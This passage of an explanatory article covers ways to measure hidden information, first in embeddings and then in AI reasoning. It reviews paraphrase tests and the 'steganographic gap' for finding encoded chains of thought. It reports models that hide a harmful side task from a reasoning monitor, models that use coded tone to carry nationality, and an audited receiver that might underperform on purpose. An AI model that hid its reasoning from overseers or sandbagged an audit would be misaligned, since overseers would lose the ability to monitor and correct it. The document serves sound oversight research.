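In the version that is easiest to run, Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed. She and the receiver then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one, since a label takes few bits if the probe gave it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

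The table gives a made-up example with 8,000 balanced yes-or-no labels. Without the embeddings, they would cost 8,000 bits.

| Labels sent | Examples used to train the probe | Bits per label, easy signal | Bits per label, hard signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Next 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Next 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Last 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | | 5,200 bits | 5,950 bits |

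The final probes are equally good, but the hard signal took more examples to learn and so has a longer description. In effect, the method summarizes the curve of leakage against sample size in one number.

Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with random labels. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). Description length gave a more sensible result, at 302,000 bits for the random labels and 173,000 for the real ones. On that layer, accuracy led to the wrong conclusion with eight of ten probe designs, and description length with none.

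*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) applied the measure to embeddings after trying to remove demographic attributes from them. A longer description after cleaning means that the attribute has become harder to learn, but it may still be present. This is because the number of bits saved is, on average, no more than the mutual information and may be far less.

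### Clues that belong to the task

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that when the attribute is correlated with the main task, a probe can rely on features of the task even if separate features reveal the attribute perfectly.

Suppose each embedding has one coordinate for gender and one for profession. For most people the two coordinates are (+1, +1) or (−1, −1), and for the exceptions they are (+3, −1) or (−3, +1). The sign of the gender coordinate always identifies gender, and a probe that uses only that coordinate puts the closest cases 1 unit from the boundary between the groups. With weights of 0.8 on gender and 0.6 on profession, the typical cases are 1.4 units away and the exceptions 1.8. Training that maximizes the margin will therefore favor these weights over gender alone. Deleting the probe's direction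 then removes some of the information about profession and leaves some of the information about gender.

To test this, Kumar and colleagues applied iterative nullspace projection to classifiers that did not use the attribute at all. A good removal method should have left them unchanged. One task was to detect whether one sentence contradicted another, and the attribute was the presence of negation words such as "never". The classifier's accuracy fell to chance at every level of correlation above zero. In an artificial task, stopping the erasure early left the classifier more dependent on the attribute than before. Kumar and colleagues recommend running this check on any removal method.

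Correlation also changes the baseline. Suppose that gender matches a two-valued task label in 80% of cases, and that an embedding contains only the task label. A probe can predict gender from it with 80% accuracy. A probe could score the same on an embedding that contains a blurred copy of gender and no task label, so the score alone doesn't show whether the eraser worked. To tell the two apart, the auditor can test the probe on people who share a task label, half of them men and half women. The probe then scores 50% on the embedding with only the task label, and still scores 80% on the one with the blurred copy.

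The test on toxic prompts had a similar complication. A prompt's topic alone was enough to predict toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The reversible edit's score of 71.3% before reversal was therefore about as low as any method could reach while keeping the topic intact.

When Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier adversarially on the contradiction task, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at a level that depended on the correlation, as one would expect after complete removal. But the classifier was still using the negation words. They detected this with a spuriousness score, which looks only at cases where the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without a negation word:

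spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the tested classifier) / (accuracy of a clean classifier)|

The clean classifier is trained on data where the attribute never varies. If it is right on 80% of these cases and the tested classifier is right on 60%, the score is 0.25.

This measures whether a classifier uses the attribute, which often matters more for fairness. Kumar and colleagues point out that the 2018 tweet experiments showed only that the attribute was present in the embeddings. Its presence is enough to harm someone who wants to keep the attribute private.

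### Why attacks give only lower bounds

The best possible adversary would know how common each embedding is in each group and would always pick the group in which it is more common. Nobody can estimate these frequencies for ordinary neural embeddings, because there are too many possible vectors. No real attack can beat this adversary, so an attack's true accuracy is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. A better attack can raise that bound, but failed attacks don't establish an upper bound, however many there are.

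Lower bounds have their own limit when the hidden information is large. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered methods that take N samples and return a figure that the mutual information exceeds with at least 99% probability, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that, for N of at least 50, such a method will almost always return a figure no higher than

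2 ln N + 5

The limit is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. It is about 27 bits with 1,000 samples and about 47 bits with a million.

This is because a sample can't show how many rare values it missed. If you draw 1,000 tickets from a hat that holds 100 million different ones, putting each back before the next draw, there is only about a 0.5% chance of drawing any ticket twice. You would almost certainly draw 1,000 different tickets from a hat that holds a trillion trillion, too. A method that must be right about both hats therefore can't certify more than 100 million tickets after seeing 1,000 different ones.

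The theorem doesn't make it harder to detect leakage of gender or any other small attribute, since a two-valued attribute carries at most one bit. It sets no upper limit on how much information is present, and it allows anyone who knows something about the distribution to report a higher figure. For example, if an auditor plants 1,000 random 128-bit messages and a decoder fixed in advance recovers all of them, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 126 bits get through per message. This is possible because the auditor chose how to generate the messages and so knows their distribution.

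An estimate of mutual information can be accurate without being a guaranteed upper or lower bound. McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating two entropies and subtracting one from the other. In a test where the true mutual information was 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2. But each entropy estimate tends to be too high, so their difference can be too high or too low.

### Upper bounds by construction

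We can put an upper bound on any adversary's accuracy if the cleaner can produce only a few different outputs. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) uses a decision tree to sort people into a small number of cells and gives everyone in a cell the same embedding. The best adversary is then easy to work out. Suppose 50% of men fall into cell A, 30% into B and 20% into C, compared with 45%, 33% and 22% of women. The best strategy is to guess "man" for A and "woman" for B and C. It is right for 50% of men and 55% of women, an average of 52.5%, and no amount of computing power can improve on that.

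In practice, the shares come from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues put confidence intervals around them and calculate a bound that holds with high probability. The bound applies to any classifier someone might train, provided that new people come from the same population as the sample. Some of these bounds were lower than the unfairness that researchers had measured with earlier methods.

The same idea works for text. If a model can pass on only one of 16 fixed sentences at each step, it can't hide more than 4 bits per step, whatever code it uses.

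Adding noise can also put an upper bound on an adversary's accuracy. If no two embeddings are further apart than a distance d, and the cleaner adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10d to every coordinate, no adversary can tell two equally common groups apart more than 52% of the time. Noise on that scale would also hide most of what makes the embeddings useful. If the adversary gets 1,000 copies of each embedding, each with separately drawn noise, the bound rises to 94%.

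Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, compared a bound of this kind with a ladder of real attacks. They studied a training method that limits how much any one example can change a model and then adds noise. It guarantees differential privacy, and at ε = 2 an adversary who starts with even odds can be right at most about 88% of the time about whether a particular example was in the training data. (This ignores a small allowance for failure.)

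The researchers trained models on images of handwritten digits and attacked them with increasingly powerful adversaries. Realistic adversaries recovered much less than the bound allowed. An adversary with every power the proof permits, including watching each training step and tampering with the updates, reached the bound. A new proof could therefore lower the bound only by assuming a weaker adversary. The realistic adversaries may have recovered less because they really are weaker, or because nobody has found their best attack.

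*Capacity Bounded Differential Privacy* (2019) assumes a weaker adversary, such as one limited to linear functions, and shows that this often gives a stronger guarantee. Jovanović and colleagues reject such assumptions for embeddings that other people will use, because whoever releases them can't control what others train on them.

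## How can leakage be measured when nobody knows what is hidden?

An auditor who doesn't know what a text hides can still look for the effects of a hidden message. If a model relies on a message in the wording of its reasoning, paraphrasing that reasoning should make its answers worse. The original text should also help that model more than it helps a similar model that can't read the message. Anthropic paraphrased the reasoning of three of its Claude models and found almost no loss of accuracy in mathematics, but accuracy would also hold up if a hidden message survived the paraphrasing. Both tests work only on tasks where the hidden message is useful.

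### Rewording the reasoning

The simplest test is to paraphrase a model's reasoning, give it back to the model and see whether the answers get worse. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) tested this and concluded that the benefit of writing out the steps did not seem to come from the exact phrasing. But the paper predates the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to train reasoning models, and a private code would be most likely to develop during that training.

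The test can also give a false positive, since a model may do worse just because its reasoning looks unfamiliar. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, saw signs of this in an exploratory experiment. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, without any paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by 7%.

### Training two copies

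Roger's main experiment gave a model the chance to get used to the new style. Anwar and colleagues call the method paraphrase-and-distill, where distilling means training one model to imitate another's output. It has four steps:

1. Collect chains of thought that led a reasoning model to correct answers.
2. Have another model paraphrase them.
3. Take two copies of the base model, which is the reasoning model as it was before reinforcement learning. Train one to write reasoning like the originals and the other to write reasoning like the paraphrases.
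4. Compare the two copies on new problems, with each writing its own reasoning from start to finish.

If the reasoning model relied on a code in its wording and the paraphraser removed that code, the copy trained on paraphrases could not learn it and should solve fewer problems.

Roger used 10,000 chains of thought about mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the paraphraser. The two copies scored almost the same on MATH. Paraphrasing the text in separate pieces, which made the style less consistent, gave slightly worse results. Part of that difference may come from the data, because Roger discarded the roughly 10% of texts whose length had changed by more than a quarter only in the main experiment. Weaker base models did much worse overall, but which version they trained on made little difference.

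Models that learned to answer with no reasoning, or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly, so extra tokens alone could not replace the reasoning. Roger also deleted words at random from the training texts, which should damage a fragile code. Deleting 5% of the words lowered accuracy slightly and deleting 20% lowered it a lot, but the loss was about the same for original and paraphrased texts. Roger considers this result ambiguous because base models struggle to imitate badly damaged text whether or not it contains a code.

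Anthropic has since repeated the test on stronger models. The *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test with 11,000 mathematical transcripts and a newer paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that copied fewer long passages. The two copies performed very similarly on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports the same outcome with 9,000 transcripts and an internal maths test. Both tests used reasoning from checkpoints taken after most of the reinforcement learning but before training had finished. Anthropic expects a code would develop gradually, so it believes the final models would give similar results.

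It is less clear whether the test has remained routine. The contents page of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a section on how well overseers can monitor the chain of thought, but none on encoded content. Anthropic may still run the test, and there is now more reason to. The *System Card* describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning.

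All three published results concern mathematics, where a model has little reason to hide anything. Anthropic also runs a test in which a model must complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor that reads its reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 referred to the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so 26% of the time. Opus 4.6 may have left the side task out or referred to it less suspiciously, and the maths test can't distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic warns that a model that doesn't use a code may still leave out information a monitor needs.

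### Two readings of every result

Anwar and colleagues object that paraphrase-and-distill is hard to interpret whichever way it comes out.

| Result | Intended reading | Other possible readings |
|---|---|---|
| The copies perform equally well | The wording hid nothing useful | The message survived paraphrasing, or neither copy learned the code |
| The copy trained on paraphrases does worse | Paraphrasing removed a useful message | Paraphrasing damaged the content, or made the text harder to learn from |

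In their own tests on loan summaries, a mild paraphraser left most planted signals readable and a harsh one damaged the content, which shows that two of these alternatives are realistic. But they tested only the paraphrasing step and did not train copies, so they have not shown how often the full method would lead to the wrong conclusion.

We can check whether the copies failed to learn a code by comparing the copy trained on the original texts with the reasoning model that wrote them. If the copy does about as well, it has probably learned whatever made the texts useful. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the copy did only slightly worse than the model, so it is unlikely that the copies failed to learn a code.

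Roger had raised most of these problems in the original post and tried to limit them. A paraphraser might change the wording too little, or change it so consistently that the code survives in a new form. Roger therefore told the paraphraser to follow standard rules of style and added some randomness to its word choice. Its style might also be hard for the base model to learn, so Roger asked for common formats.

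Roger also cautions that hidden reasoning might have helped the original model discover good methods during reinforcement learning, and that even perfectly paraphrased examples would pass those methods on. The second copy could then do well without any code, even if the original model needed one to become so capable.

A paraphraser can also damage the content, as one of the published examples shows. The original text correctly works out that the cosecant of 330° is −2, then introduces a double-check. The paraphrase gives the same result but adds "This is wrong" before the check. The copy trained on such paraphrases did almost as well as the other copy, so equal scores don't prove that the paraphraser kept the meaning intact either.

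In the comments on the post, one reply tries to put a limit on what the test could have missed. Suppose that paraphrasing removes at least a fraction f of the benefit of any code. The full benefit is then at most

difference between the copies / f

The reply assumes that f is at least 20% and arrives at a limit of about 7 percentage points, which implies that the copies differed by about 1.4 points. Reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points in total, so at most about a seventh of its benefit could have come from a code. A difference of 5 points would be much more worrying, because it would raise the limit to 25 points, or up to half of the benefit.

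The formula sets no useful limit if f is close to zero, as it may be for a signal carried by the meaning. The difference between the copies also needs to be measured precisely. The 2025 examination had 30 questions across its two papers, and each copy of Opus 4.6 made 16 attempts per question. If the test used both papers, that is 480 answers per copy, and chance alone could make two equally good copies differ by up to about 6 points, so a test of that size could miss the 5-point difference that would cause concern.

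### The steganographic gap

Older methods of detecting hidden messages compare a suspicious text with texts known to be innocent, which nobody has for the reasoning of a new model. They also fail if the text carrying the message is statistically identical to ordinary text. Anwar and colleagues instead measure what different readers can do with the text. They compare a receiver, which may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know it. When a model may be hiding its own reasoning, it is both the sender and the receiver.

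The auditor chooses a task with known answers and a way of scoring it, such as the percentage of correct answers. For each reader, let U be the best average score it can reach. The gain from the text Z is the score with the text minus the score without it:

I_rec = U_rec(with Z) − U_rec(without Z)

I_sen = U_sen(with Z) − U_sen(without Z)

These are versions of usable information in which a score on a task replaces the logarithmic penalty. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two gains, and the normalised gap divides that difference by the receiver's gain:

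Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

Here is an example with made-up accuracies.

| | Without the text | With the text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 50% | 90% | 40 points |
| Sentinel | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 0.75, so the sentinel could not get three-quarters of the benefit that the receiver got from the text. If the sentinel had instead improved from 40% to 80%, the gap would be zero, even though the receiver would still have scored 10 points higher.

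The normalised gap can be misleading by itself. If the text raised the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 52% and didn't help the sentinel at all, the normalised gap would be 1, its maximum, even though the receiver gained only 2 percentage points. If the receiver gains nothing, the normalised gap is undefined because it would require dividing by zero.

The gap measures how useful a hidden message is for the task, regardless of its length. A single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines a loan decision, while a long message irrelevant to the task produces none.

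In most of their experiments, Anwar and colleagues estimated the gap by giving both models the same prompts and making them answer immediately, so any gain had to come from the text they read. If a model did worse with the text than without it, they counted its gain as zero, because the best possible reader could always ignore the text.

### Does the gap find known signals?

Anwar and colleagues first tested the measure by making a growing share of the reasoning unreadable to the sentinel while the receiver saw the original. When both were the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. With a weaker sentinel, the gap was negative while most of the text was still readable, because the reasoning helped the weaker model more.

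They then trained models to keep track of coin flips in code words. For the largest code, the normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that knew none of the code words and 0.29 with one that knew half of them. The second sentinel lacked two code words. The sentinel in another pair also lacked two, but the gap there was 0.70. The number of unfamiliar words was therefore a poor guide to how much the sentinel could understand.

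The six signals planted in loan summaries allowed a comparison with paraphrasing. The sentinel, the comparison model, was trained on ordinary summaries and judged them correctly about 68% of the time. The table gives the receiver's accuracy minus the sentinel's, in percentage points. This difference equals the gap if the two models would do equally well without a summary.

| Signal | Original summaries | After mild paraphrasing | After harsh paraphrasing |
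|---|---|---|---|
| Layout A | 52 | 51 | 13 |
| Layout B | 34 | 29 | 8 |
| Wording A | 28 | 12 | −32 |
| Wording B | 27 | −23 | −21 |
| Meaning A | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Meaning B | 28 | 29 | 30 |

The gap was positive for every signal in the original summaries. Paraphrasing hardly changed it for the signals carried by meaning, so an auditor could tell they were still there. This is the main advantage over paraphrase-and-distill, in which a signal that survives paraphrasing looks the same as no signal.

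The negative figures are harder to interpret because the receivers had not retrained on paraphrased summaries. The definition allows a receiver to ignore the text and guess, which would give it 50%. After harsh paraphrasing, the sentinel was right about 70% of the time on Wording A, so the true gap there can't be below about −20 points. The measured gap of −32 is therefore not evidence that the signal had gone.

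A sentinel that is bad at reading the summaries causes the opposite error, making the gap too large. On summaries with Layout A, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time, apparently because they looked so unlike the ones it had trained on. When Anwar and colleagues had it rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65%, which would cut the gap from 52 points to about 35. Rewriting didn't help with Meaning A. Those summaries contained misleading statements that only the receiver had learned to ignore, so the researchers believe the large gap was real.

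More time to think also helped the sentinel in the coin-flip task. The researchers made it keep reasoning about the coded text until it reached a set length. As they raised that length, the gap shrank and the sentinel worked out the meaning of the code words more often. Overseers can give their monitor the same extra time, so a gap that closes with a little more reasoning is a smaller obstacle for them.

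### When every reader can see the signal

A second loan experiment shows why finding no gap doesn't rule out leakage. Anwar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train another model to summarise applications and decide from the summaries. Nationality again determined the correct decision. Training penalised any mention of nationality but rewarded a positive tone for one nationality and a negative tone for the other. The model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with the 70% possible from finances alone.

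The researchers then removed nationality from the applications and asked two questions about each applicant, with and without the summary. The trained model was the receiver, and the same model before this training was the sentinel.

| Question | Receiver's gain | Sentinel's gain | Accuracy with the summary (receiver, sentinel) | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the applicant's nationality? | 0 points | 0 points | 44%, 46% | 0 |
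| What will the loan decision be? | 11 points | about 22 points | 88%, 88% | −1 |

On the loan decision, both models could read the tone. Without the summary, the sentinel was about 66% accurate and the other model 77%, so the sentinel gained twice as much from the summary and the normalised gap was negative. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summaries were not steganographic by their definition, since any capable model could use the signal.

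Yet nationality still determined who got a loan. The lack of a positive gap would badly mislead a bank that wanted to prevent this. The bank would need to look at the gains themselves, because a gap of zero can mean either that both readers learned a lot from the text or that neither learned anything.

The zero for nationality also doesn't show that the summaries removed that information. Nationality and the correct decision always went together in this data, so anyone who knew the rule could predict nationality from the predicted decision, with the same 88% accuracy. The models failed because they didn't know the rule. As with embeddings, a classifier trained on labelled examples would have been a stronger test than a direct question.

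A model that starts with a public signal may later switch to a private one. Anwar and colleagues based this experiment on one by Farquhar and colleagues, but saw only the first stage, in which the model used tone. In the earlier experiment, the model also began with tone, but after much more training it switched to a private code that did produce a positive gap.

### Explaining the message instead of deleting it

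A paraphraser can shrink the gap by destroying the message, which lowers the receiver's gain, or by explaining it, which raises the sentinel's gain. Anwar and colleagues trained a paraphraser on the coin-flip task with a penalty for changing the receiver's answer, so it explained the message. This nearly closed the gap, and the receiver kept its gain.

This can be more useful to an overseer than deletion, which would stop the model from using the message but leave no record of what it was. It also avoids the usual conflict between removing a signal and keeping the content, because the signal stays in the text in a form others can read.

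However, the training needs a task with known answers and a receiver that already reads the code. A paraphraser could also earn the reward by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the text, which would help the sentinel without revealing how the model reasoned. In this experiment the paraphraser did translate the code words, but researchers would need to check this again with a stronger paraphraser or a harder task.

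### What the gap can miss

The auditor has to choose a task to which the hidden message is relevant. In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues used a code that disguised words but left numbers unchanged. When the task was to answer a maths problem, the gap was close to zero because the numbers were enough. When the task was to say whether the text mentioned being under evaluation, the same kind of code produced a large gap.

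No finite list of tasks can detect every hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any such list, some hidden message produces no gap on any task in the list but a gap of 50 percentage points on another. Such a message must be useless for every task on the list, so each added task leaves fewer messages that could go unnoticed. Auditors can therefore start with the threats that worry them most, such as a model passing on ways to cheat a test. The researchers also suggest methods that wouldn't need a task with known answers, such as having both models fill in missing parts of the text, but these are still proposals.

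A message may also be useless until the receiver learns something else. Suppose the auditor's question has a yes-or-no answer, and a hidden message encodes only whether that answer matches a fair coin toss, with heads for yes. The receiver can learn nothing about the answer from the message alone, so there is no gap, but it knows the answer once it also sees the coin. In practice, the missing piece could be a file that exists only where the model is in use, or a sign that nobody is testing the model. The audit would also miss a message that the receiver stores and acts on after the audit ends.

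Choosing the sentinel is also difficult. Suppose a text contains a single number, which is the correct answer (0 or 1) plus some random noise. A receiver that uses the best cut-off is right 69% of the time. A sentinel too weak to use the number always answers 1 and is right 50% of the time, so there is a 19-point gap even though nobody has hidden anything. Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several sentinels, since a gap that persists with capable ones is better evidence of a code.

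A more capable model isn't always a better sentinel, though. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write in a code, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the more advanced GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family share patterns that help them decode each other's text. But a sentinel that is too similar to the receiver may already have learned the code, and an exact copy of the receiver would always give a gap of zero. For the strongest models, there may be no equally capable reader that is certain not to have learned the code. The same problem arises in choosing a trusted paraphraser.

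Finally, a receiver that knows about the audit could deliberately do worse to close the gap. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than deliberately failing an ordinary test. A receiver that ignored its own reasoning entirely would look suspicious, so it would have to do about as well as the sentinel. Auditors can make the sentinel's performance hard to match by keeping its identity secret or by using several sentinels of different ability.
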